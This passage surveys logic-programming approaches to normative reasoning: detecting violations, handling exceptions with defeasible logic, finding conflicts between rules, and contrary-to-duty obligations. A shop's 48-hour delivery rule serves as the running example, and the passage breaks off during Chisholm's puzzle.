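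Under the definition, an obligation survives if the norm is repealed after the situation that triggered it. Suppose the shop drops its 48-hour rule at hour 60. It acknowledged payment for order 2 at hour 20, when the rule was in force, so it must still supply the order by hour 68. An order whose payment it acknowledges at hour 65 has no such deadline.

In their introduction, however, Akinkunmi and Babalola write that one must determine whether the norm was valid when the violation took place. For obligations, this test is worse than the formal definition. By this test, the shop did nothing wrong with order 2, because the rule no longer existed at hour 68. A shop about to miss a deadline could therefore avoid the violation by repealing the rule an hour beforehand. And if the shop had adopted the 48-hour rule only at hour 30, it would have broken the rule at hour 68, even though nobody had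 promised the customer anything when the payment came in.

Fornara's obligations can also remain active after a contract ends. When an employment contract ends, the employer's duty to pay a salary at the end of each month is cancelled and cannot become active again. But the duty to pay for the last month is already active, so the employer can still violate it.

For prohibitions, the test in the introduction is better than the formal definition. A prohibited act has a definite time, so the program should check whether the norm was in force then. Take the weather rule, which bans parking until 3:15 if it rains from 2:10 to 3:00. If the city repeals the ban at 2:50, the formal definition makes it invalid for the whole shower, so a driver who parked at 2:20 counts as breaking no rule, even though the ban was in force at the time. If the city instead repeals the ban at 3:05, the ban counts as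 valid for the shower, so a driver who parks at 3:10 counts as violating it even though it has been repealed.

The formal definition also mishandles some amendments. Suppose the city repeals the ban and re-enacts it with new wording at the same moment, under the same name. The definition lets a repeal at time *t* cancel an enactment at time *t*, so the reworded ban is never valid. Giving the new version its own name avoids this.

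### Doing something once and keeping it so

An agent fulfils an *achievement obligation* by doing something at least once within the time limit. For example, the Prime Minister must visit the Queen during the parliamentary break. A *maintenance obligation* requires something to remain true throughout a period. Akinkunmi and Babalola, who give the Prime Minister example, take the distinction from Governatori and colleagues and call "example 2" in their own paper a maintenance obligation. If they mean their second norm, which requires students to register for courses, this is a mistake, because a student complies by registering once.

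The violation rules suit achievement obligations. Suppose the shop also has a maintenance obligation to keep a helpline open for 48 hours after acknowledging a payment. For order 1, the line must stay open from hour 10 to hour 58. The shop opens it at hour 10, closes it at hour 30, reopens it at hour 31 and closes it at hour 58. Under the rule for achievement obligations, the shop conformed despite the one-hour gap, because an act of the right type took place between hours 10 and 30, inside the window. The result would be the same if the shop had opened the line for only five minutes.

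The programmer could instead require a single act that covers the whole window, starting by hour 10 and ending no earlier than hour 58. In the paper's notation, this is `and(le(B,E), ge(E,tdisp(E,48)))`. The program then detects the gap. But two staff members might keep the line open in consecutive shifts, from hour 10 to 34 and from 34 to 58. If the log records their shifts separately, neither shift covers the whole window, so the program reports a violation even though the line never closed.

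A norm can sometimes be expressed well as a prohibition. Akinkunmi and Babalola mention a norm that anyone who takes a fasting blood sugar test should have fasted for the previous 12 hours. Because fasting consists of not eating, a prohibition on eating during those hours expresses this norm. A prohibition on closing the helpline is less suitable because a shop that never opened the line would not violate it.

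It is more reliable to check a state than to look for acts. The 2018 notation applies obligations only to types of action, so this rule adds a new term, `keep`:

```
violate(A, N, S) :-
    normpos(A, keep(F), S, within(K), N), valid(N, S),
    time_s(S, _, End), now(T),
    H = End..End+K, H <= T, not holds(F, H).
```

The variable H takes the value of each whole hour in the window up to the present. If the log has no record that the line was open at hour 30, the program derives a violation at that hour.

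This rule has no `expired` condition because the shop can't undo the gap by keeping the line open afterwards. An agent can break a maintenance obligation before its period ends, but nobody can confirm that it conformed until then. The reverse is true of achievement obligations, where an agent can conform early but its failure usually becomes certain only at the deadline. Adding `expired` to every violation rule would therefore delay the report about the helpline from hour 30 to hour 59.

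### Naming the situation or the time

Akinkunmi and Babalola contrast their treatment of violations with the timed violations of Stratulat, Clerin-Debart and Enjalbert. As they describe that work, an agent that must act during an interval has violated the obligation at time *t* if the interval ended before *t* and the agent hasn't acted. They consider this approach flawed because they think a violation is best understood as happening under particular circumstances, not at a particular time. They find it more meaningful to report that Mr X broke the promptness rule for the CSC777 class of 1 April 2016 than that he failed to report to a lecture theatre between 10:00 and 10:10 that day.

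The report about the class is more useful because Mr X learns from it which class he was late for and which rule he broke. The situation also distinguishes violations that happen at the same time. If the shop acknowledges two payments at hour 20 and supplies neither order, both deadlines pass at hour 68, but the violations have different situations.

However, Stratulat and colleagues' timed rule requires the interval to have ended, a condition missing from the rule in "General Norms as Logic Programs", so it would not classify order 3 as a violation at hour 80. The corrected program includes this condition and still names the situation in its conclusion.

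The situation alone is also not enough to distinguish some violations. Suppose a driver parks at 2:20 during the shower, drives off and parks again at 2:40. The program derives the same statement both times, with the same driver, norm and situation, so it records one violation. The statement would need to include the act or its time for the program to record two.

*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) presents a logic for simulations in which agents react to one another's misconduct. Each violation records the norm, the agent, what the agent did or failed to do, when the norm began to apply and when the violation occurred. The times distinguish repeated violations, so an agent that litters twice in a plaza commits two violations. The logic defines violations by acting and violations by omission separately, and a violation by omission occurs only if a deadline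 has been reached.

The recorded time also shows whether a violation is new. In their logic, once an agent has violated a norm, it stays true that the agent has violated it. Likewise, the shop's program derives the violation for order 2 at hour 69 and in every later run. A rule that issued a fine whenever it found a violation could therefore charge the shop again every hour. If the violation includes its time, the rule can issue the fine only when that time is the present.

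For repeated duties, Mellema and Dignum compare the number of deadlines with the number of times the agent has acted. A tenant who pays twice before the first deadline doesn't violate the norm at the second deadline. A rule with a separate window for each month could wrongly reject the early payment. Because of this counting, however, their logic can't represent two simultaneous obligations under the same norm with different deadlines, so a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until May's deadline has passed or May's rent is paid. Separate tokens for each month would avoid this limit.

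By 2021, Akinkunmi and Babalola had themselves assigned times to violations. They give a broken obligation the longest interval that satisfies the time constraint. For order 2, this is hour 20 to hour 68, the whole period in which the shop could have complied. A program that needs to know when the shop became late must take the end of the interval. They give a broken prohibition the time of the forbidden act, so the driver's two stops at 2:20 and 2:40 become separate violations.

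Time also matters in contracts. Lopes Cardoso's thesis on electronic contracting gives obligations flexible time windows and lets agents reason explicitly about violations of them. A customer might accept a delivery that is an hour late but cancel an order that is a week late, and a violation labelled with only the norm and the acknowledgement doesn't distinguish the two. The best label for a violation probably contains the agent, the norm, the situation and the time.

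### How new the labels were

In 1994, Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa attached a number to each violation to show which norm the agent had broken, according to Mellema and Dignum. The number couldn't distinguish repeated violations of the same norm, which left room for an improvement like the one Akinkunmi and Babalola proposed in 2018. They described their inferences, which identify both the norm and the situation, as "novel in the literature", although identifying the norm was not new.

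Others had also separated repeated violations before 2018. Whenever an event activates one of Fornara's obligations, an external program copies the obligation so the system can monitor each activation separately. If an employer must pay a salary every month for a year, the obligation is activated twelve times, and missing March's payment is a separate violation from missing April's. Mellema and Dignum also describe monitoring systems by Álvarez-Napagao and colleagues from 2011 onwards that use norm instances to connect a norm's details with its violation and the sanctions.

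The claim of novelty may still hold for the exact combination of a logic program and a conclusion that contains the norm's name and a named situation as separate terms, which other rules can use. This is a modest improvement in notation that is useful to a programmer, but other researchers had already found ways to identify which norm an agent broke and on which occasion. *A norm enforcement mechanism for a time-constrained conditional normative framework* (Akinkunmi and Babalola, 2020) presents norm identity in its abstract as a feature of the system and doesn't repeat the claim that it is new.

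### From a violation to a sanction

Labelling a violation is most useful when another rule responds to it. In NetBill, the timeout rule detects the unpaid debt and imposes the suspension in one step. Recording the violation in a separate statement lets several rules respond to it. For example, an online marketplace could charge a shop a fee for each late delivery and also lower its rating after the third one.

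The 2021 system of Akinkunmi and Babalola, which they say they implemented in a logic programming environment, links violations to sanctions through three more norms. They use the same form of rule as ordinary norms:

- An enforcing agent must notify the violator, within a time limit, of an action that would repair the breach.
- The violator must carry out that action within its own time limit.
- If the violator doesn't, the enforcing agent must impose a sanction.

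Suppose the marketplace tells the shop at hour 75 to refund the delivery charge for order 2 within 24 hours. If the shop pays the refund at hour 90, it avoids the sanction but has still violated the 48-hour rule. The enforcing agent can also violate its duties, and the program can detect this with the same violation rules. Akinkunmi and Babalola print a rule for inferring that an agent has met an obligation but not the rule for inferring a violation, so it is unclear from the paper whether the implementation waits for a deadline to pass before it infers one.

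The appropriate response to a breach can depend on why the agent committed it. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates three tasks: monitoring what agents observably do, assessing what type of disobedience it is, and choosing the response. Trolls are sanctioned but have no say in reforming the rules, while some other disobedience is also recorded as a sign that a rule may need reform. The violation rules perform only the monitoring, so they can establish that the shop broke `ship48` but not why.

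Sanctions also make false violations harder to correct. If the clerk finds the delivery note for order 2 at hour 90, the program withdraws the violation, but this does not refund a fine that the shop paid at hour 80. The marketplace needs a rule that refunds a fine when the violation behind it is withdrawn, and the program must record the fine and its reason so that this rule can apply. Notifying the shop before imposing a sanction reduces the risk of a mistaken one, because the shop can look for the missing note first.

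## Exceptions and conflicts between rules

A shop that also sells made-to-order furniture can't supply every order within 48 hours of acknowledging payment, so it needs an exception to its own rule. The rule may also conflict with another, such as a ban on shipping during a storm.

### Three ways to write an exception

The most direct way is to add a negated condition to the rule:

```
normpos(shop, obl(supply(O)), ack(O), within(48), ship48) :-
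    acknowledged(O, _), not made_to_order(O).
```

If the shop later exempts orders that a customer has asked it to hold, the programmer must add `not on_hold(O)` to the existing rule. An exception with two conditions, such as one for goods that are made to order and weigh over 30 kilograms, needs a helper predicate, because `not` applies to one statement at a time.

The programmer can instead collect the exceptions under a predicate of their own:

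```
normpos(shop, obl(supply(O)), ack(O), within(48), ship48) :-
    acknowledged(O, _), not exempt(ship48, O).
exempt(ship48, O) :- made_to_order(O).
```

The exemption for held orders is then one extra rule, `exempt(ship48, O) :- on_hold(O)`, and the 48-hour rule stays as it is. But an exception may have its own exceptions. If customers can pay a rush fee to get made-to-order goods within 48 hours, the programmer must add `not rush_fee(O)` to the rule about made-to-order goods.

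*Defeasible logic*, which Donald Nute introduced, puts the exception in a rule that competes with the original:

```
ship48:  acknowledged(O)   ⇒  duty(O)
custom:  made_to_order(O)  ⇒  ¬duty(O)
custom > ship48
```

Here `duty(O)` is short for the duty to supply O within 48 hours. The arrow means that the conclusion normally holds, and the last line makes `custom` the stronger rule. The other two changes need only new lines:

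```
hold:  on_hold(O)                    ⇒  ¬duty(O)
rush:  acknowledged(O), rush_fee(O)  ⇒  duty(O)
hold > ship48
rush > custom
```

| Method | To add an exception | To add an exception to an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Negated condition | Edit the rule | Edit the rule and add a helper predicate |
| Exception predicate | Add a rule | Edit the exception |
| Stronger rule | Add a rule and a priority | Add a rule and a priority |

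Competing rules need the least editing but are harder to review. A search for `exempt(ship48` finds every exception to the 48-hour rule, whereas a competing rule could be anywhere in the program, and somebody has to rank it.

Competing rules also don't work in ordinary answer set programming (ASP). If a program derives both `duty(order4)` and `-duty(order4)`, it has no answer set, so it loses its conclusions about every other order too. *Defeasible Systems in Legal Reasoning* (Calegari et al.) shows this with rules about a doctor's liability for harming a patient. The ASP solver Clingo found no answer set until the liability rule itself included a `not` condition for doctors who had used the relevant knowledge correctly.

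### How defeasible logic reaches a conclusion

A defeasible theory consists of facts, rules and a *superiority relation*, which gives some rules priority over others. Governatori and Rotolo's *Changing Legal Systems* describes three kinds of rule. The conclusion of a *strict* rule always holds if the rule's premises are indisputable. The conclusion of a *defeasible* rule holds unless there is sufficient evidence against it. A *defeater* can block a conclusion but can't establish the opposite. For example, an illegible address might cast doubt on a shop's duty to supply an order within 48 hours without showing that the shop has no such duty.

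Take order 4, a made-to-order table for which the customer has paid the rush fee. The program proves `duty(order4)` in three steps:

1. It looks for a strict or defeasible rule for the duty whose conditions it can prove. The shop has acknowledged the payment, so `ship48` applies.
2. It collects the rules for the opposite conclusion, which are `custom` and `hold`.
3. It must answer each of them, either by showing that a condition fails or by finding an applicable rule for the duty that is stronger. Nobody has asked the shop to hold the order, so `hold` doesn't apply. `custom` applies, but `rush` is stronger.

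The duty therefore holds. The rule that defeats the counterargument doesn't have to be the one that started the proof. Here, `custom` would have defeated `ship48` alone. If the customer then asks the shop to hold the table, `hold` also applies. No rule for the duty is stronger than `hold`, so the duty can no longer be proved.

If two applicable rules conflict and neither is stronger, the logic derives neither conclusion. An exception therefore needs a higher rank only if the program has to conclude that there is no duty. An unranked rule or a defeater is enough to stop the program from deriving a duty.

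A logic program can carry out this procedure if it treats the rules as data. *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* uses a translation of this kind, called a meta-program. A much reduced version, without strict rules, looks like this:

```
holds(P)     :- supports(R, P), not blocked(P).
blocked(P)   :- attacks(S, P), not beaten(S, P).
beaten(S, P) :- attacks(S, P), supports(R, P), stronger(R, S).

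supports(ship48, duty(O)) :- acknowledged(O, _).
supports(rush, duty(O))   :- acknowledged(O, _), rush_fee(O).
attacks(custom, duty(O))  :- made_to_order(O).
attacks(hold, duty(O))    :- on_hold(O).
stronger(rush, custom).
```

The first three lines correspond to the three steps and never change. The others describe the shop's rules.

Priorities add little to the computing time. In *Representation results for defeasible logic*, Antoniou, Billington and colleagues (2001) showed how to replace defeaters and the superiority relation with ordinary rules. A preparatory step enlarges a theory by a factor of 3, replacing defeaters enlarges it by another factor of 3, and replacing the superiority relation enlarges it by a factor of 4. A program can then compute all the conclusions in time proportional to the theory's size. But this result applies to rules without variables, so the shop would need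 a copy of each rule for every order.

The ranking can also change with time. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of water restrictions in South East Queensland in January 2007. Odd-numbered properties could water their gardens on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, and even-numbered ones on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays. One rule forbids watering, and two others permit it, one for odd-numbered properties and one for even-numbered properties. On Mondays the prohibition outranks both permissions. On Tuesdays the permission for odd-numbered properties outranks the prohibition, but the prohibition must still outrank the permission for even-numbered properties, or the program would derive neither a ban nor a permission for them.

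### Adding times to conditions and effects

*Temporalised Normative Positions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor, 2005) attaches a time to each statement, so a condition at time $t$ can have an effect at $t \pm k$. An effect at the earlier time, $t - k$, suits duties of advance notice, such as the robotic car's duty to notify a garage 24 hours before it arrives.

When Akinkunmi and Babalola translate the 48-hour rule into this form, order 2 produces an obligation at hour 68. Read literally, this means the shop has no duty at hour 50. If the obligation then persists, it starts at the deadline and continues afterwards, but a rule that says "within 48 hours" should create an obligation that applies before the deadline.

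The logic allows a better translation because it distinguishes *transient* conclusions, which hold at one instant, from *persistent* ones. A persistent conclusion continues until something ends it, like a fluent in the event calculus. Governatori and colleagues, in their work on norm modifications, give the example of a duty to pay damages after a car crash, which lasts until someone pays. They contrast it with the duty not to speak loudly in a church, which lasts only while the person is inside. The shop's duty resembles the damages:

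```
ship48:  acknowledged(O) : t   ⇒  obl(supply(O)) : t     (persistent)
done:    supplied(O) : t       ⇒  ¬obl(supply(O)) : t
late:    acknowledged(O) : t, obl(supply(O)) : t+48
                               ⇒  overdue(O) : t+48
```

The duty for order 2 starts at hour 20. No delivery has ended it by hour 68, so it still holds then and the order is overdue. A delivery at exactly hour 68 would have been on time, because `done` would have ended the duty at that hour.

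Akinkunmi and Babalola also object that a rule of this form relates only two points in time, whereas a condition such as snowfall has a beginning and an end. Governatori and Terenziani (2007) soon removed this limitation in *Temporal extensions to defeasible logic* by adding facts with a duration and delays between condition and effect, and they proved that the logic kept its computational properties.

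### Can the program tell which rule was broken?

Akinkunmi and Babalola mainly object that a program using the 2005 logic can't identify which norm an agent has violated. They argue that putting a norm's condition and effect on opposite sides of an implication "makes it impossible to give an identity" to the norm. This is wrong as a general claim, because each rule in standard defeasible logic has a unique name, as *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) sets out, and the superiority relation couldn't rank the rules without these names.

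A derived obligation doesn't include the name of the rule that produced it, so we need the proof to find the rule. *A Deontic Argumentation Framework Based on Deontic Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, 2018) represents an argument as a tree in which the branches from each conclusion to its premises are labelled with the rule's name. A program that keeps the tree can name the rule when it reports a violation.

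In the meta-program, the names are already terms that other rules can use. It's tempting to blame every rule that supports a duty the shop has missed, but this blames too many. Both `ship48` and `rush` support the duty for order 4, yet made-to-order goods are exempt from `ship48`, so only the rush terms apply. The program should blame a rule only if that rule is stronger than each of its opponents:

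```
unanswered(R, P) :- supports(R, P), attacks(S, P), not stronger(R, S).
broken(R, O) :- supports(R, duty(O)), not unanswered(R, duty(O)), late(O).
```

The predicate `late(O)` is true if the shop has missed the deadline. These rules still do not settle the case where two exceptions apply and a different rule defeats each of them. The duty then holds, but no single rule accounts for it.

Exceptions written as competing rules can also block more than intended, which the exception predicate avoids. `exempt(ship48, O)` removes only the token that ends in `ship48`. The rule `custom` attacks the conclusion, so if an online marketplace's own 48-hour rule also concludes `duty(O)`, `custom` blocks that as well, and the shop exempts itself from the marketplace's rule. The programmer can prevent this by ranking the marketplace's rule above `custom`, or by including a rule's name in its conclusion,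 as Akinkunmi and Babalola do.

### Finding conflicts

To detect a conflict, a program must first turn general norms into specific ones, as Akinkunmi and Babalola point out, and deriving tokens does this. Once the shop's program has a token for each order, it can calculate the window for supply and check whether a ban leaves any of it free:

```
window(O, N, From, From+K) :-
    normpos(shop, obl(supply(O)), S, within(K), N), time_s(S, _, From).
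banned(H) :- ban(From, To), H = From..To.
can_comply(O, N) :- window(O, N, From, To), H = From..To, not banned(H).
clash(O, N) :- window(O, N, _, _), not can_comply(O, N).
```

For brevity, the ban is a fact, such as `ban(30, 100)`, instead of a token. A ban from hour 30 to 100 overlaps most of order 2's window but leaves time to comply, while a ban from 15 to 70 leaves none:

| Order | Window | Hours free under a ban from 30 to 100 | Hours free under a ban from 15 to 70 |
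|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 58 | 10 to 29 | 10 to 14 |
| 2 | 20 to 68 | 20 to 29 | None |
| 3 | 50 to 98 | None | 71 to 98 |

The shop supplied order 1 at hour 40, so under either ban it met its duty but broke the ban. This is an ordinary violation, not a conflict, because the shop could have supplied the order earlier.

The program checks each hour against all the bans together, so it also finds a clash when two shorter bans cover a window that neither covers alone. However, it treats supplying an order as instantaneous. If a delivery takes 12 hours, the free hours from 20 to 29 are too few for order 2.

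Delay can also turn compatible norms into conflicting ones. Under the ban from hour 30 to hour 100, the shop can still supply order 2 at hour 25. If it hasn't done so by hour 30, every remaining hour in the window falls under the ban. Adding `now(T), H >= T` to the rule for `can_comply` makes the program report the conflict, although a warning at hour 20 would be more useful.

A designer can look for conflicts before any customer has ordered anything, by letting the solver invent an order:

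```
1 { acknowledged(test, 0..100) } 1.
```

This line produces a separate answer set for each possible hour of acknowledgement. With a ban from hour 15 to hour 70, the program derives a clash for hours 15 to 22. The program still turns the general rule into specific duties, as Akinkunmi and Babalola say it must, but the facts it uses can be hypothetical.

Programmers can easily make a mistake when resolving a clash. Suppose the owner decides that a ban takes priority, and the programmer writes `exempt(ship48, O) :- clash(O, ship48)`. The exemption removes the token. Without the token there is no window, so there is no clash and no exemption, and the token returns. This contradiction leaves the program with no answer set. It is safer to keep the token, record the shop as excused, and check for the excuse in the violation rule.

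Defeasible logic instead detects conflicts by comparing statements. In the 2018 framework of Governatori and colleagues, an obligation to supply conflicts with a prohibition on supplying and with a permission not to supply. A permission to supply and a permission not to supply are compatible. This method works for duties that apply at a single moment, but it would be too strict for the shop if combined with persistent obligations. A stronger ban from hour 30 to 40 would end the duty for order 2 at hour 30, and the duty wouldn't resume at hour 41, even though the shop would still have more than a day to deliver.

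### Deontic formulas inside logic programs

The shop's program treats `obl(supply(order2))` as a name without internal logic. If a rule derives a single obligation to supply the order and send an invoice, the program doesn't infer an obligation to supply the order unless a programmer adds a rule for this.

Gonçalves and Alferes (2012), in *Specifying and reasoning about normative systems in deontic logic programming*, build the inference into the language. In a *deontic logic program*, each rule has the form

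$$\varphi \leftarrow \psi_1, \ldots, \psi_n, \textit{not } \delta_1, \ldots, \textit{not } \delta_m$$

where every $\varphi$, $\psi$ and $\delta$ can be a formula of standard deontic logic instead of a simple statement. The rule derives $\varphi$ if each $\psi$ holds and the program can't derive any $\delta$. Exceptions are therefore `not` conditions, as in the first two methods for the shop.

Deontic formulas depend on one another. For example, a set that contains $O(p \wedge q)$ should also contain $Op$. An ordinary answer set can be any collection of statements that passes the test for answer sets, so it may lack formulas that follow from its members. Gonçalves and Alferes therefore require each candidate set to be a theory of deontic logic, which contains everything that follows from its members. They can also define when two normative systems are equivalent, which would let a designer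 check that a rewritten rulebook means the same as the old one. They leave updating norms to future work.

Cabalar and Moar, in *deolingo*, extend Clingo with operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. Their *default obligation* holds unless the program derives a permission not to comply, so a permission to supply made-to-order goods late would act as an exception. Standard deontic logic never allows the same act to be both obligatory and forbidden. deolingo rejects this combination only while the program has no evidence that the act happened or didn't happen:

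```
:- Op, Fp, not p, not -p.
```

`Op` means that *p* is obligatory and `Fp` that it is forbidden. If a shop is both obliged and forbidden to supply an order now, the program has no answer set. Once the shop supplies the order, it has broken the prohibition and the program is consistent again. The program can then derive what follows from the breach. However, the lack of an answer set doesn't show which rules clash, whereas `clash(order2, ship48)` at least partly does.

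Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, took the meta-program approach and measured its performance on a recent set of benchmarks. Cabalar and Moar point out that such systems compute with ASP but have a different input language. Someone with an existing ASP program for hospital scheduling, for example, couldn't simply add norms to it. Deolingo is meant to make this possible.

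### Rules that change other rules

A shop's rulebook also changes over time, and some of its rules govern those changes. In the 2005 system of Governatori and colleagues, a rule can have another rule as its conclusion, so a program can derive that a norm has changed. One type of change, *substitution*, replaces all or part of a rule. Another, *derogation*, creates an exception. For example, if the tax rate in Italy is 30% but residents of Emilia Romagna pay 25%, the derogation adds two rules. One derives the 25% rate for residents of the region, and the other is a defeater that blocks the 30% rate for them. The system also lists twelve pairs of changes, such as annulling a rule and replacing it, that conflict only if they take effect at the same instant.

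Removing a rule raises the question of what happens to its past effects. *Abrogation* usually leaves them in place, while *annulment* cancels them as if the rule had never existed. Governatori and Rotolo illustrate this with a chain of four rules, which can be adapted to the shop:

- The 48-hour rule gives the shop a duty to supply order 2.
- If the shop has that duty and misses the deadline, it owes a late fee.
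- If it owes a late fee, the marketplace lowers its rating.
- If the marketplace upholds a customer's complaint, it also lowers the rating.

The shop misses the deadline and the marketplace upholds a complaint. If somebody then abrogates the 48-hour rule, the shop still owes the fee and keeps its lower rating. If they annul it instead, the duty and the fee disappear, but the rating stays low because of the complaint.

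Annulment is difficult in a logic whose conclusions persist. Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues explain in *Variants of Temporal Defeasible Logics for Modelling Norm Modifications* that cancelling the annulled rule's own conclusion isn't enough. If that conclusion is a duty from which the program has already derived a late fee, the fee remains after the duty is cancelled. They therefore trace all conclusions that may depend on the annulled rule and add rules that mark those conclusions as void unless they have independent support. Their four-rule example needs eight additional rules.

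The shop's ASP program has the opposite difficulty. It derives everything again each time it runs, so deleting the 48-hour rule annuls it. If the later steps in the chain are also rules in the program, the duty and the fee disappear while the complaint keeps the rating low. Abrogating the rule is harder, because the program needs dates of enactment and repeal to preserve the rule's earlier effects.

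Deleting the rule also deletes its history. *Variants of Temporal Defeasible Logics* gives the example of a law from 2001 that is annulled in 2005. A search in 2007 for the laws in force in 2001 shouldn't find it, but the same search of the legal system as it stood in 2004 should. The logic therefore gives each rule two times, one for when the rule is in force and one for the version of the legal system that contains it. The shop's program would need both to explain why the marketplace charged a late fee at hour 70 under a rule that the current rulebook treats as never having existed.

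## Norms as constraints, and duties that follow a breach

Until now the shop's program has derived each duty as a conclusion and then looked for an act that fulfils it. A programmer can also write the norm as an integrity constraint, so that the solver discards every course of events in which the shop breaks it. When the shop acknowledges payment for order 3 at hour 50, for example, this program lists the hours at which it may deliver:

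```
1 { supplied(order3, 50..110) } 1.
on_time(order3) :- supplied(order3, T), T <= 98.
:- not on_time(order3).
```

The first line lets the solver choose any one hour from 50 to 110 for the order to arrive, which gives 61 courses of events. The constraint removes the 12 in which the order arrives after hour 98, and 49 remain. The program never derives a statement that the shop must supply the order. The duty shows only in the fact that the order arrives by hour 98 in every remaining answer set.

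### Deontic logic as a set of constraints

Gupta and colleagues translate whole deontic theories in this way:

| Norm | Constraint | Worlds it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| *p* is obligatory | `:- not p.` | Those in which the program can't derive *p* |
| *p* is impermissible | `:- not -p.` | Those in which it can't derive that *p* is false |
| *p* is permissible | `:- -p.` | Those in which it derives that *p* is false |

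A condition goes into the body, so "if it rains, you must close the window" becomes `:- rain, not closed.`

They see this as an answer to an old philosophical problem. An instruction such as "close the window" seems to be neither true nor false, yet people draw inferences from instructions, as Jørgensen pointed out in 1937. A constraint doesn't have to be true or false either, because it restricts which worlds are acceptable.

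Strangely, the translation makes a permission work like a ban on openly declining the permitted act. If a shop may offer gift wrapping, the constraint `:- -gift_wrap.` excludes every world in which it is explicitly false that the shop offers it. In the usual semantics of deontic logic, a permission only requires that at least one acceptable world contains the permitted act, whereas a constraint applies to all of them.

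### When every world contains the breach

The shop has already missed the deadline for order 2, so it has nothing left to plan for that order. If the programmer adds `:- not on_time(order2).` to the record of events, the program has no answer set and so can't report the breach.

Gupta and colleagues accept that people break their obligations, and they say that the program must then drop the constraint. They do this with a rule that refers to its own negation. For the shop, it could be:

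```
excused(order2) :- not on_time(order2), not excused(order2).
excused(order2) :- storm.
```

Suppose the order is late and there was no storm. If a candidate set lacks `excused(order2)`, the first rule derives it, so the set fails. If the set contains `excused(order2)`, the test for answer sets deletes the first rule, and no other rule supports the statement, so the set fails again. The first rule therefore has the same effect as the constraint. If there was a storm, the second rule supports `excused(order2)` and the first has no effect, so the program keeps its answer set.

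In the longest example, John borrows a car from his friend Smith and must return it. If he does return it, he must do so by noon and with the battery about as full as before. A wrecked car, an illness or a lack of money can excuse him from one or more of these duties. In one test, John falls ill at hour 8 and returns the car at hour 14, and the program produces an answer set that includes `fail_to_return_by_noon`. If John were late without an excuse, no rule would support that statement and the program would have no answer set. The program can therefore describe excused failures but not the unexcused ones that marketplace operators want to charge for.

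Gupta and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no concept of violation. They compare it with Alan Ross Anderson's 1958 proposal, which defined an obligation as something whose omission necessarily leads to a sanction. They object that some duties, such as being kind to strangers, carry no sanction. The objection to Anderson is fair, but a program can record that somebody was unkind without attaching a sanction.

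### Expected events and actual events

A norm can be a constraint without excluding breaches if it governs what ought to happen and leaves what does happen alone. Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues, in *Mapping Deontic Operators to Abductive Expectations*, use this approach for societies of agents whose internal workings nobody can inspect. They write $\mathbf{H}$ for an event that happened, $\mathbf{E}$ for one that ought to happen and $\mathbf{EN}$ for one that ought not to. An obligation is a positive expectation $\mathbf{E}$, a prohibition is a negative expectation $\mathbf{EN}$, and a permission is the negation of $\mathbf{EN}$. In this notation, the shop's rule is:

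$$\mathbf{H}(\text{acknowledge}(O), T) \rightarrow \mathbf{E}(\text{supply}(O), T') \wedge T \le T' \le T + 48$$

Their proof procedure, SCIFF, uses abduction, as the agents of Sadri and colleagues do. When the shop acknowledges order 2 at hour 20, SCIFF assumes an expectation that the shop supplies it at some time from 20 to 68. To check compliance, it compares the expectations with the history. The expectations are fulfilled if these two conditions can hold for every event $p$ without contradicting the history:

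$$\mathbf{E}(p) \rightarrow \mathbf{H}(p) \qquad\qquad \mathbf{EN}(p) \rightarrow \neg\mathbf{H}(p)$$

If these conditions do not hold, there is a violation. The conditions are only a test. Alberti and colleagues point out that a programmer could add them to the norms themselves, but the program would then conclude that expected events had happened. For example, it would conclude from the shop's duty to supply order 2 that the shop had supplied it.

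An unmatched expectation isn't a violation while the history is open, because the event may still occur. Closing the history at hour 80 means declaring that nothing more will happen. The program then correctly finds a violation for order 2, but it also finds one for order 3, which the shop still had 18 hours to deliver. An expectation also contains only an event and a time, so it doesn't identify the norm it came from.

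Alberti and colleagues leave recovery from violations to future work. In *Abductive Logic Programming for normative reasoning and ontologies*, Gavanelli, Lamma and colleagues present a later version of the framework that rejects any solution in which a forbidden event happens. They acknowledge that this makes "John must not smoke" equivalent in practice to "John does not smoke", and say that other work could add recovery actions instead.

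### Obligatory means true in all the best solutions

In *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, Kowalski and Satoh keep constraints unbreakable but write the breach into them as a worse alternative. A library rule against keeping overdue books becomes a constraint that each person either has no overdue books or is liable to a fine. A reader who keeps a book too long still satisfies the constraint, but in the less desirable way.

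The framework has four parts, $\langle P, G, A, < \rangle$. $P$ is a logic program that describes the world, $G$ is the set of goals that must come true, and $A$ contains the assumptions that may be added to $P$ to achieve them. The ordering $<$ ranks the resulting models, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. A proposition $p$ is obligatory if it is true in every best model that satisfies $G$.

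Suppose the shop's goal is "supply on time or refund", and models without a refund are better than models with one. The shop can supply on time, give a refund or do both. The best model contains only timely supply, so supplying on time is obligatory. Once the deadline has passed, the program removes timely supply from the possible assumptions. The only remaining model contains a refund, so the refund becomes obligatory without the program deriving a violation.

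Kowalski and Satoh note that an agent can satisfy "if A then B" by doing B after A happens, by doing B in advance, or by preventing A. A shop could therefore comply with the 48-hour rule by never acknowledging a payment, so the preference ordering has to rank this option below serving customers. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, object that Kowalski and Satoh offer no systematic way to define such preferences.

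### Chisholm's puzzle

The shop's duty to give a refund is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that an agent acquires by breaking another obligation. In 1963, Roderick Chisholm showed that such duties are surprisingly hard to express in logic. His example has four statements:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
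4. He doesn't go.

Nobody finds this story contradictory. Jones has let his neighbours down, and he shouldn't make matters worse by leaving them waiting for him. But standard deontic logic derives a contradiction. With $O$ for "it ought to be that", the statements are:

$$O\,\textit{go} \qquad O(\textit{go} \rightarrow \textit{tell}) \qquad \neg\textit{go} \rightarrow O\,\neg\textit{tell} \qquad \neg\textit{go}$$

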